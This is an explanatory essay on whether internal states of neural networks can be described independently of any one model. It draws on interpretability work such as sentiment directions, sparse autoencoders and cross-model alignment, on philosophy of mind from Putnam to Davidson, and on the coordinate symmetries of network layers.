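# Model-independent descriptions of internal states in neural networks

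## What a model-independent description of an internal state is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on its data. Nobody writes down the rules that the trained network follows. Interpretability researchers try to recover them, and much of their work is naming things inside a network. They report, for example, that one pattern of internal activity stands for a dog's head, another for positive sentiment, and another for deception. They find each pattern in a particular network and usually describe it in terms that make sense only for that network. A *model-independent description* of an internal state does not refer to any one network's neurons, coordinates or weights, so a second network could also satisfy it.

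Model-independent descriptions raise two questions. The first is whether anyone can give one at a fine *grain*, with much more detail than "it represents sentiment". The second is whether such a description, where one exists, determines the behaviour or mental state it is meant to track.

### Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of *layers*. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation* or hidden state. In OpenAI's GPT2-small (2019), the list has 768 entries, so the word "terrible" in a film review becomes 768 unlabelled numbers at one layer and a different 768 at the next.

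A *neuron* is a single unit of a layer, and its activity is one number. Researchers can sometimes understand a network by studying its neurons one at a time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves of one particular orientation. They also found neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, but they could find no property that all three share. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls such neurons polysemantic and explains that their discovery led researchers to other units of analysis.

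The usual replacement is a *direction*, a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. An activation's position along a direction is a single number. On a sentiment direction, "wonderful" would probably lie far to one side, "terrible" far to the other, and "table" near the middle.

Researchers find and test directions in several ways. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote template film reviews with adjectives such as "incredible" or "horrible" and trained a probe to distinguish positive from negative reviews using only the activations. *Steering* means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. When the same researchers added growing negative multiples of a sentiment direction as the model continued a glowing review,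 the continuations turned steadily more negative and stayed roughly coherent. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then name each direction by looking at the text that activates it. The best-known example is a Golden Gate Bridge direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that turning that direction up pulled the model's text towards the bridge.

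### From neuron numbers to ordinary words

Suppose a researcher finds that neuron 4,112 in a network is highly active whenever the text is favourable. "Neuron 4,112 is high" is then informative only about that network, because 4,112 is just a position in a list. If we swapped the neuron with neuron 7, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the network would compute the same function. Nothing makes a second training run produce the same numbering, and a smaller network may have no neuron 4,112.

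Better candidates exist, and they differ in how far they leave the network behind.

| Kind of description | Example for positive sentiment | What still ties it to one network |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron index | "Neuron 4,112 is high" | The numbering of the units |
| Direction in its own coordinates | "The activation lies far along (0.03, −0.11, …)" | The axes of one layer |
| Relations among directions | "The direction for English text nearly coincides with the one for Javanese text" | No named part, but a way of measuring angles |
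| Causal role | "Favourable words produce the state, and the state makes 'great' a likelier next word than 'terrible'" | No named part, but some way to find the state that plays the role |
| Ordinary label | "It represents positive sentiment" | Nothing |

A direction expressed in a model's own coordinates is almost as model-dependent as a neuron index. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares emotion directions from models that take both images and text.

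For pairs that include the model Ministral-3, that study found cosines near zero (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). After the researchers fitted a map from one model's space to the other's, the cosines for image-derived directions rose to between 0.64 and 0.72, and steering with the mapped directions worked. SAE dictionaries have the same limit. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of code models, points out that each dictionary belongs to one model and that no correspondence between two dictionaries exists in advance.

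Relations between directions are easier to compare across models than the directions themselves. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares sentiment directions for single languages with one multilingual direction within each of three models. The cosine between the Javanese and multilingual directions is 0.970 in Llama-3.2 and 0.937 in Qwen-3. A reader can compare these two numbers because neither includes coordinates, even though the vectors used to calculate them are not comparable across models.

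The template reviews also illustrate causal role. Tigges and colleagues traced how GPT2-small completes them and identified nine attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Some pick up the sentiment words, heads 7.1 and 7.5 write a summary onto the word "movie", and others read from both the sentiment words and "movie" to produce the verdict. The head numbers are specific to GPT2-small, but another model could carry out the same steps with different heads.

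An ordinary label applies to any network but leaves out nearly all the detail. Some states may have no such label, as Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses but people have no words for.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes precise the trade-off between how many networks a description covers and how much detail it contains. It argues that a claim about more than one trained model must state when two representations count as the same. Ignoring more differences between representations extends a description to more networks but makes it less detailed. For example, rotating a layer's axes changes every coordinate but preserves angles, while stretching the axes unevenly changes the angles too.

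### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" can mean a part of the network or something in its input, and the distinction matters here. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for interpretability researchers, collects examples of both uses from Olah and colleagues. In one sentence, features are "connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network. In another, a neuron detects "the eyes and whiskers of a cat", which are in the picture.

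Philosophers distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the internal component that carries it, such as a neuron or a direction, from its *content*, which is what it represents, such as positive sentiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends these terms. Under this distinction, what a network represents and how it does so are separate research questions.

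Two networks can represent the same content with different activation patterns. Tigges and colleagues found sentiment directions in both GPT2-small and EleutherAI's Pythia-1.4b.

 

The activations of GPT2-small have 768 entries and those of Pythia-1.4b have 2,048, so computing the angle between a direction in one model and a direction in the other requires first building a map between the two spaces.

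Even within one network, more than one structure may carry the same content. Tigges and colleagues used five methods to find a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT2-small, including the probe and subtracting the average "negative" activation from the average "positive" one. The resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, compared with at most 0.02 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues interpreted them as noisy approximations of one underlying direction, which is plausible. But Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model may be only one of several structures that carry the same concept.

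### The universality hypothesis

A description of a vehicle can apply across networks only if different networks form similar vehicles. The *universality hypothesis* is the conjecture that they do. Olah and colleagues state it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, included curve detectors in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They also warned that a high correlation between two units does not show that both detect the same thing, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies respond to many of the same pictures.

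Olah and colleagues wrote that if the universality hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features", but that if it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) consider claims of universality premature. They attribute the similarities between artificial networks and brains to overlap in the conditions under which the systems develop, rather than to convergence on one best picture of reality. On that view, a description could be independent of any single model and still hold only for models that developed under similar conditions.

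### The linear representation hypothesis and Smith's critique

The *linear representation hypothesis* concerns the form that vehicles take. Lee and colleagues trace its current use to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and others, which proposed that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) splits the idea into two parts: meaningful directions exist, and activations decompose into them. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, an activation h has the form

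h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where b is a constant offset, each W is the direction of one feature and each x measures how strongly that feature is present. The activation for a sentence from a warm review in French might be the offset plus a large amount of "positive sentiment" plus a large amount of "French". The list of features can be longer than the list of neurons, because a space of many dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles. This packing goes by the name of superposition.

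The hypothesis does better with some choices of content than with others. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 per cent.

In 2024, Lewis Smith, then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguished two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version holds that some of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong version holds that all of them are. Smith accepted the weak version and doubted the strong one. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples that support his doubt that every feature is a single direction. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one type of recurrent network stores a token's position in nested shells.

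Smith's own argument goes deeper than the geometry and draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even if a chess player has an inner picture of the board, choosing a move on it is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board, and a further inner picture would only postpone the problem. At some point, machinery must do the right thing without a stored item that represents the rule it follows. Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, and although some variable records that choice, perhaps nothing short of the whole system records the reason for it.

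One can reply that language models contain no search procedure of this kind, and Smith would be surprised to find one in their weights. He offers the case as proof that tacit computation is possible. One can also broaden the word "feature" to cover circles, shells and any other structures found later, but this protects the hypothesis by making it hard to test.

Smith also doubts that a longer list of features is a finer description. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six directions are enough to describe this, but a large enough SAE may learn nine features, one for each coloured shape, and that longer list omits how the network combines colour and shape. If he is right, researchers could match every feature in one network with a feature in another and still lack a full description of what either network computes.

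### What it takes to fix a correlate

A description's *correlate* is the behaviour or mental state it is meant to track. A description *fixes* a correlate if no two states that satisfy the description differ in that correlate. Read strictly, a claim that a description fixes a correlate is refuted by one counterexample.

Most findings in interpretability are weaker and statistical. Within one model, the correlate may be much more common among states that satisfy the description than among other states. A finding across models requires the same to hold in networks that were not used to define the description. The description must also be the same in every model, so strong links in two models do not establish a link across them if each description is a direction in that model's own coordinates.

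The sentiment direction shows that a state can have a solid statistical link to the output within one model without strictly fixing it. Tigges and colleagues took 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews and swapped only the sentiment coordinate within each pair, at a single layer of Pythia-1.4b. With their best direction, the swap flipped the model's sentiment classification in 53.5 per cent of cases, against 0.6 per cent for a random direction. In the other 46.5 per cent, the classification stayed the same even though the state now had the opposite phrase's sentiment coordinate. The best direction came from a method trained directly on the effect of such swaps, whereas the direction found by a probe flipped only 16.8 per cent.

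Two internal states can share the label "positive sentiment" and still differ in ways that change what the model writes. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the label leaves out. The researchers wrote favourable and unfavourable versions of 221 everyday events, each for several tones and audiences, and ran the texts through a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model. Every model had a stable sentiment direction, but removing it from the difference between the representations of a favourable and an unfavourable text left 83 to 91 per cent of the length of that difference. Some of the remainder may reflect wording. Some of it tracked tone, and steering Llama along that part changed the tone of its output while keeping the requested sentiment in 98.7 per cent of cases.

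Linking concepts across models requires a map between the models' activation spaces. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translates concept directions from a Gemma model into a Llama model and uses them to steer the Llama model. With the angle-preserving alignment method, the translated directions scored 5.6 points lower on steering success than Llama's own, averaged over layers. Much of the effect therefore transfers, but the description now consists of a direction and a fitted map, and the map depends on both networks.

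All these experiments concern the sentiment of a text and the words a model produces in response. Whether the model itself is pleased or displeased is a separate question, and a direction that sorts film reviews by sentiment is not evidence either way.

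## Philosophical arguments for and against shared descriptions

Long before language models existed, philosophers argued about whether two creatures that are both in pain, or both believe that dogs have fur, share something inside them that a neuroscientist could describe. The same arguments apply to neural networks if weights and activations take the place of brain states.

### Multiple realisability

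In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers defended the *type identity theory*, the view that each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state, much as the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. If they were right, a single physical description would apply to every creature in pain and to no others.

Hilary Putnam published the best-known objection to the theory that each kind of mental state is a physical-chemical state in 1967. Putnam (1975) explains in *The nature of mental states* that a defender of the theory has to find a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they feel pain, and that no physically possible creature incapable of pain could be in. Because the theory covers every kind of mental state, one exception refutes it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is one. For instance, both mammals and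 octopuses can be hungry, but the physical states behind their hunger probably differ.

Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*, meaning that one mental kind has many physical realisers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* adds more exotic realisers of pain, such as electronic states in a suitably programmed computer and green slime in extraterrestrials.

Putnam's premise is a conjecture, since he gives no physiological data on hungry octopuses. He also mentions a case that weighs against it. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet have almost identical structures. He allows that evolution might likewise converge on a single physical correlate of pain, but he considers this an ambitious hypothesis. The universality hypothesis is a similar conjecture about convergence, but through training rather than evolution.

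A defender of type identity could define "the mammalian state or the octopus state" as a single physical state. Putnam dismisses this as ad hoc. Jerry Fodor gave a fuller reason for rejecting it in "Special Sciences" (1974), using the example of money. Economists generalise about monetary exchanges, which can involve coins, signed cheques or strings of shells. A physical description of them all would be an open-ended list. Each item on the list obeys the laws of physics, but no law of physics concerns the list as a whole, and studying some items gives little basis for predicting what others will be like. For neural networks, the equivalent would be "direction v in Llama, or direction w in Mistral, or …". This description may be true of every model on the list, but it doesn't help identify the state in a new model.

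A milder response limits each identity to one species. David Lewis suggested in 1969 that pain might be one state in humans and another in molluscs. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they find a separate sentiment direction for each model. This approach works well enough in practice, but it does not provide a description that applies across models.

Multiple realisability counts only against shared descriptions in physical terms, and Putnam's own theory of pain offers a different kind. He treats an organism as a *probabilistic automaton*, a system defined by a table. For each state and each set of sensory inputs, the table lists the probabilities of the next state and of the organism's movements. The table alone defines the states, so a creature could be in one of them whatever it is made of. In state 1, for example, the sight of food might lead to eating with probability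 0.9 and then to state 2, where it leads to eating with probability 0.1.

But this functional description also has a problem with its level of detail. The table defines each state by its relations to the others, so two organisms whose tables differ in one row have, strictly speaking, no state in common. Putnam therefore asks only that different species have "more or less similar" transition probabilities, within limits he admits are wide and vague. Under wide limits, an animal is thirsty if it looks for drink when deprived and stops when it has had enough. This description applies to many species but contains little detail, and narrowing the limits adds detail until the description may apply to only one animal.

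### The grain reply

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale think that philosophers accepted multiple realisability because they compared minds and brains at different grains. *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), a conference paper that they expanded in 1999, starts from how neuroscientists map brains. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a famous map of the human cortex in 1909, drew on 55 species of mammals and gave the same number to areas that he considered equivalent. Researchers often study macaques to understand human vision. Brain-imaging researchers fit many people's brains to common coordinates and still find clear signals when they average the activity. These methods would fail if every brain carried out its functions in its own way.

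According to Bechtel and Mundale, philosophers who say that humans and octopuses share the state of hunger describe hunger very coarsely, but describe brains finely enough to make any two species differ. The table shows the result of each combination of coarse and fine descriptions.

| | Coarse description of the brain | Fine description of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| **Coarse description of hunger** ("it seeks food") | One mental kind, one brain kind | One mental kind, many brain kinds |
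| **Fine description of hunger** (which foods, how the animal seeks them, under what conditions) | Many mental kinds, one brain kind | Many mental kinds, each with its own brain kind |

Multiple realisation appears only in the top right cell. Mental kinds and brain kinds match one to one when both are described at the same grain.

Bechtel and Mundale's reply draws mostly on evidence from mammals, while Putnam's example is an octopus. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a discussion of their argument, objects that they rely on homologous brain structures, which are inherited from a common ancestor, and that the relevant evidence would come from similar structures that evolved independently. The same caution applies to neural networks. Two language models with nearly the same architecture and training data are a bit like close relatives, so a feature they share is weaker evidence of convergence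 than one shared by very different systems.

The idea of matching grains is also unclear. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a blog post on the philosophy of neuroscience, points out that we can rank vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision from coarse to fine, but asks what the corresponding scale for brains would be. Without an answer, the reply may become unfalsifiable. Bechtel and Mundale write that when different brain activity seems to leave a mental state unchanged, researchers have usually described the mental state too coarsely. If researchers can always refine the mental description until they find a difference, nothing could count as multiple realisation.

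Two neural networks that differ only in the order of their neurons behave identically, so even the finest description of their behaviour will contain no difference to match the physical one. Bechtel and Mundale could reasonably respond that the order of the neurons should not be part of the physical description. But then they would need to specify which physical differences count, as Yao and colleagues demand for comparisons between trained models.

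Even if the grain reply succeeds, it does not provide a detailed shared description. In the bottom right cell, each finely described mental state has its own brain state, but perhaps only one creature is ever in that state. The reply defends the claim that mental kinds are identical to physical kinds, which can be true even if a kind has only one member.

### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's two networks

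Some philosophers go further and doubt that certain networks contain anything that corresponds to a particular belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) built two tiny networks to make this case in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon start from how people ordinarily think about beliefs, which they call *propositional modularity*. On this view, beliefs are separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour. Because they are separate, a person can lose one and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The view also holds that there is normally a fact about which belief caused a particular inference. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. If the butler claims that he spent the evening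 at the hotel and came back on the morning train, either belief could lead Clouseau to conclude that the butler is lying, but normally there is a fact about which one did.

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A to classify sixteen propositions, ten true and six false. Each proposition is a string of sixteen binary digits, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The network has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 weights and biases. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training set. They then trained Network B the same way, adding "Fish have eggs" to the sixteen propositions.

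Their argument has four steps:

1. Many weights and hidden units contribute to each of Network A's answers, and each weight contributes to many answers. No separate part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur, so it makes no sense to ask whether that belief played a role in a particular judgement.
2. Network B stores one more proposition than Network A, but the two differ in many places. No identifiable part of the difference is the belief that fish have eggs.
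3. Training on a few more or a few fewer propositions would produce other networks that differ just as much. All of them would store the information that dogs have fur, yet they have "no projectable features in common" that the theory of such networks can describe. A projectable feature is one that supports generalising from known cases to new ones. "Made of copper" is projectable, and "in my pocket" is not.
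4. Ordinary psychology treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as a genuine kind, about which there are laws. Network theory finds only an arbitrary collection. If human memory works like these networks, beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston does not.

The conclusion holds only if human memory works this way, and Ramsey and colleagues take no position on whether it does. They also limit it to networks that spread their information widely, have hidden units with no natural interpretation, and are meant as theories of cognition itself, not of how the brain implements it.

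Step 3 matters most for shared descriptions, and the evidence for it is thin. Ramsey and colleagues printed the weights and noted how much they differ, but they report no systematic search for similarities, such as a similar arrangement of hidden activations. Differences in the weights are weak evidence because two runs on exactly the same propositions would usually end with different weights if they started from different random ones. They concede that the networks might contain a hidden code with a separate state for each proposition, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave critics to show that such a code is likely.

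Some critics proposed that a belief is the pattern of hidden activity that the proposition produces. For "Dogs have fur" in Network A, that pattern is (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues reply that a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but the network has the pattern only while it is processing the input.

Other critics identified the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the same weights underlie all of these dispositions, so one cannot be active while another is idle. This is a good reply on whether beliefs are separate causes, but it does not show that the networks have nothing in common. Networks A and B both give an output above 0.9 for 11000011 00001111, and anyone can check whether a third network with the same input code does too. This shared feature is coarse and concerns only input and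 output.

More recent networks contain some states that researchers can manipulate separately, such as the sentiment coordinate that Tigges and colleagues swapped in Pythia-1.4b. This is some evidence for the kind of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues thought possible but unlikely. However, the sentiment of a passage is a property of the current input, whereas Henry's belief about his keys is stored information, so the experiment does not show that networks store beliefs separately.

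Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, reaches a related sceptical conclusion about deep networks. He calls a model fine-grained if we can say systematically what most of its parts stand for. An ordinary regression equation is fine-grained because nearly every variable in it stands for something measurable. Duede sees no good reason to believe that the units and weights of deep networks stand for things in this way, and compares the networks to highly idealised models in physics. His claim rests on the evidence available in early 2023, so later work on directions could overturn it.

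Other critics accept what Ramsey and colleagues say about networks but reject their account of beliefs. Bogdan, a philosopher at Tulane University, denies that ordinary psychology is committed to any particular mental architecture. He regards it as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that failure to vindicate ordinary psychology does not show that it is false. Quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary view of medium-sized objects either, yet tables and chairs exist. If these critics are right, "believes that dogs have fur" can apply to any number of different systems, but only because it implies so little about what is inside them.

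### Churchland's state-space semantics

In Paul Churchland's *state-space semantics*, a concept is a position or region in a network's activation space, and concepts with similar contents lie close together. He illustrated this with a three-dimensional space of faces, in which each dimension corresponds to a property such as the width of the nose. He guessed that the human version has at least twenty dimensions.

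Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to Churchland's theory in 1992. They argued that two people's concepts can have similar positions only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing. The theory was supposed to avoid relying on sameness of meaning. Their paper *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) gives an example in which one person places Nebraska on a dimension for distance from Guadalajara and another has never heard of Guadalajara. Churchland's theory gives no rule for how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

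They also ask where the dimensions get their content. If a dimension means "red" because of its position in some further space, then the dimensions of that space need the same explanation, and so on without end. If it means "red" because red things cause activity along it, then perhaps "dog" gets its content from dogs in the same way, and position in the space isn't needed to explain what it means.

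Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, propose a way to compare networks without matching their dimensions. They show the same inputs to two networks and record the hidden activations. Within each network, they compute the distance between every pair of activations, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances for m inputs. They then correlate the two lists of distances.

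Suppose a network with two hidden units represents red as (0.1, 0.1), yellow as (0.4, 0.1) and blue as (0.1, 0.5). The distances are 0.3 from red to yellow, 0.4 from red to blue and 0.5 from yellow to blue. A network with three hidden units represents the same colours as (0.1, 0.1, 0.2), (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), so the corresponding distances are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, although the networks have different numbers of dimensions. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling either space would not change the correlation.

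Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in several ways. The "real" code represented each measurement of light as a number between 0 and 1, the "binary" code turned each measurement into eight bits, and the "Gaussian" code spread each one over five units. The "sequential" code gave only the sample's number in the data set, which carried some information about colour because the samples were in colour order. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units.

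| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same code, different starting weights, 3 hidden units | Above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian codes with one another, 3 hidden units | Above 0.8 |
| Real code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Sequential code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Real code with sequential code, second experiment | About 0.3 |

In the second experiment, the distances between hidden activations had an average correlation of only 0.232 with the distances between inputs in the real code, so the hidden layers were not simply copying the input.

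These results count against a general version of step 3 in Ramsey and colleagues' argument, because networks with different weights and numbers of units can share a feature that we can state precisely and measure in a new network. However, Laakso and Cottrell did not test Networks A and B, and the arrangement of colours that their networks shared is not a separate state for each belief.

The evidence for similarity across "species" is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both, so these three encodings were not very different. With the sequential code, which was more distinct, the correlation fell to about 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell suspect this was because they trained those networks for less time.

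The colour labels may also explain part of the high scores. Training a network pushes samples of the same colour close together and samples of different colours further apart. The same distances will therefore tend to be short in two successful networks, even if the networks arrange the five colour groups differently.

Churchland called the method a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. They replied that it compares neural spaces, whose dimensions are neurons, rather than semantic spaces, whose dimensions are properties such as hardness or weight. They argued that similar brain states need not have similar contents.

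A network that sorts five musical notes could arrange them at exactly the same distances as another network arranges five colours. If we pair each note with its corresponding colour, the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, even though one network represents sounds and the other represents colours. Laakso and Cottrell avoid such mismatches by labelling each point with the input that produced it. The labels, and the causal links between inputs and points, therefore help determine what the points represent.

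A defender of Churchland could reply that a state's content is its place in a network of relations, and that these relations should include links to the world. I think this view is reasonable, but it means that distances are only part of the description.

The same geometry can also have different effects. Fodor and Lepore imagine a group of neurons whose activity makes an animal flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain and keep their connections to one another, their activity may do something else, or nothing, depending on how the other neurons respond. The group's internal geometry therefore does not determine the animal's behaviour. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly warn that researchers can draw incorrect conclusions about mechanism from representational similarity analysis, a later method that also compares patterns of similarity.

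High similarity does not guarantee similar behaviour. An imitation diamond resembles a diamond in most respects, but people who want a diamond do not usually want an imitation. Fodor and Lepore conclude that explaining action requires contents that are the same, because similar contents can differ in the respect that matters. This requirement may be too strict for statistical explanations, which allow exceptions. But two networks with a correlation of 0.93 could still differ in any particular behaviour.

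### Davidson's anomalous monism

Donald Davidson argued in "Mental Events" (1970) that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. A strict law has no exceptions and no "other things being equal" clause. His position, *anomalous monism*, follows from three premises:

1. Some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two events under some description.
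3. No strict law uses mental descriptions to predict or explain events.

If a decision causes an arm to move, then by the second premise a strict law covers both events, and by the third, that law does not describe the decision in mental terms. The decision must therefore also have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. The same is true of every mental event that causes a physical one, but no law matches mental kinds to physical kinds.

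Davidson defends the third premise by considering how we attribute beliefs. If a woman takes an umbrella, we may conclude that she expects rain, but only if we assume that she wants to stay dry and knows what umbrellas are for. We adjust these attributions together so that they describe a broadly rational person. (Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent, relies on a similar assumption.) Physics has no such standard of rationality, so Davidson thinks that no physical criterion could conclusively settle what someone believes.

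Suppose a researcher proposes the law "Any network whose activation on this direction is above 2.0 believes that it is being tested." If a network met this condition but everything else it did made sense only if it had no such belief, Davidson would have us stop attributing the belief to it despite the activation, and the law would have an exception.

Davidson would not object to the finding that the direction identifies the belief in 97 per cent of the cases in a particular test. He accepts that rough generalisations about the mental and the physical can be true and useful. He even allows that a generalisation without exceptions could be true, although it would not be a law and so would give no assurance about new cases. But his argument does count against a strict statistical law, such as one that guarantees exactly 97 per cent in every possible network. A researcher who finds 97 per cent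 in three models therefore has to test a fourth to learn whether the figure holds there too.

The argument also has limited scope. It applies best to beliefs, desires and intentions, where rationality guides what we attribute. It does not apply to a link between an activation and the next token, since neither is described in mental terms. It can apply to a behaviour described as lying, which attributes an intention, but not to the same behaviour described physically as outputting the word "no".

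Even for beliefs, Davidson's conclusion may be less damaging than it sounds. Fodor held that the laws of most sciences outside basic physics have exceptions, yet biologists and geologists still make good predictions. Davidson's defence of the third premise is also open to doubt. We use standards of rationality when we attribute beliefs, but this does not obviously show that beliefs have no lawful connection with physical states.

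Davidson thought that the mental depends on the physical, in that two events alike in every physical respect cannot differ mentally. A complete physical description would therefore fix the mental state, even without a law linking the two. But only exact physical duplicates would fit that description, so it could not be used to compare two different models.

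## What mathematics says about which features are unique

Two networks can differ in nearly every weight and activation and still give the same output for every input. A model-independent description of what two such networks compute can include only quantities that are the same in both.

### Changing coordinates at one layer

Suppose we multiply the activation h at one layer by an invertible matrix M, then by M⁻¹ before the next layer uses it. The two multiplications cancel, so the network computes the same function. If we can merge M into the weights that produce h and M⁻¹ into the weights applied to it, we don't need to add anything to the network.

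Suppose a layer has two neurons and the activation h = (1, 2). The next layer computes two scores, each the dot product of h with a list of weights called a *readout*. The readouts are w = (3, −1) and u = (1, 3), so the first score is w·h = 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. Suppose the first score measures positive sentiment and the second measures formality. Now let M be the shear with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which adds the second coordinate to the first. The activation becomes h′ = Mh = (3, 2). To keep the scores the same, we multiply each readout by the transpose of M⁻¹.

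| Quantity | Before the shear | After the shear |
|---|---|---|
| Activation h | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Sentiment readout w | (3, −1) | (3, −4) |
| Formality readout u | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Sentiment score w·h | 1 | 1 |
| Formality score u·h | 7 | 7 |
| w·u | 0 | −5 |
| Angle between w and u | 90° | About 117° |

Both scores stay the same, but the readouts are no longer perpendicular. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives the general rule that the product of a readout and a change in activation is intrinsic to the network. The angles between readouts stay the same only if M acts on them as a rotation or reflection, possibly rescaling them all by the same factor.

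Steering along the sentiment readout can have different side effects in two networks that compute the same function. In the original network, steering along w raises the sentiment score and leaves the formality score unchanged, because w·u = 0. In the altered network, steering along the sentiment readout, (3, −4), lowers the formality score. The side effects differ because this method uses a readout as if it were a change in activation, but M transforms the two differently.

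Shears also change the distances that Laakso and Cottrell compared and the cosines between sentiment directions for different languages. These distances and cosines belong in a model-independent description only if shears do not count as harmless changes.

The blog post *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* allows any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, including curved ones such as a switch to polar coordinates. Suppose a layer turns 512 numbers into another 512, but its output depends only on a 22-number summary of its input. No reversible change of coordinates can remove that bottleneck. The post argues that, close to any one input, the size of the bottleneck is the only property that all these changes preserve. Over a wider region they also preserve topology, such as whether the activations that lead to a given output form a line or a circle. They do not preserve sparsity, because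 we can always choose coordinates in which a layer looks sparse. The post's guess is that bottlenecks of this kind would account for a bit less than half of what interpretability needs.

| Permitted change | Example | What survives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | Swapping neurons 7 and 4,112 | The activity of each neuron | The numbering |
| Rotation or reflection | Turning the axes by 30 degrees | Lengths, distances and angles | The activity of single neurons |
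| Any invertible linear map | The shear M | Which properties a linear probe can read | Lengths, distances and angles |
| Any smooth reversible map | Polar coordinates | Bottlenecks and topology | Which properties a linear probe can read |

### Which changes the architecture allows

A nonlinear function between M and M⁻¹ can prevent them from merging with the existing weights. In many networks, a layer multiplies by a weight matrix and then applies an *elementwise nonlinearity*, a function that acts on each neuron separately. The common choice ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −2) into (1, 0). If we apply the shear first, (1, −2) becomes (−1, −2). ReLU turns that into (0, 0), and no later matrix can recover (1, 0) from (0, 0).

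Reordering the neurons in a ReLU network doesn't change the function it computes, and neither does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. According to a commenter on the blog post, these are the only symmetries of a ReLU network, except in special cases where a network could compute the same function with fewer parameters. The commenter adds that training may push real networks towards those special cases. With smoother activation functions such as GELU, the rescaling is no longer a symmetry.

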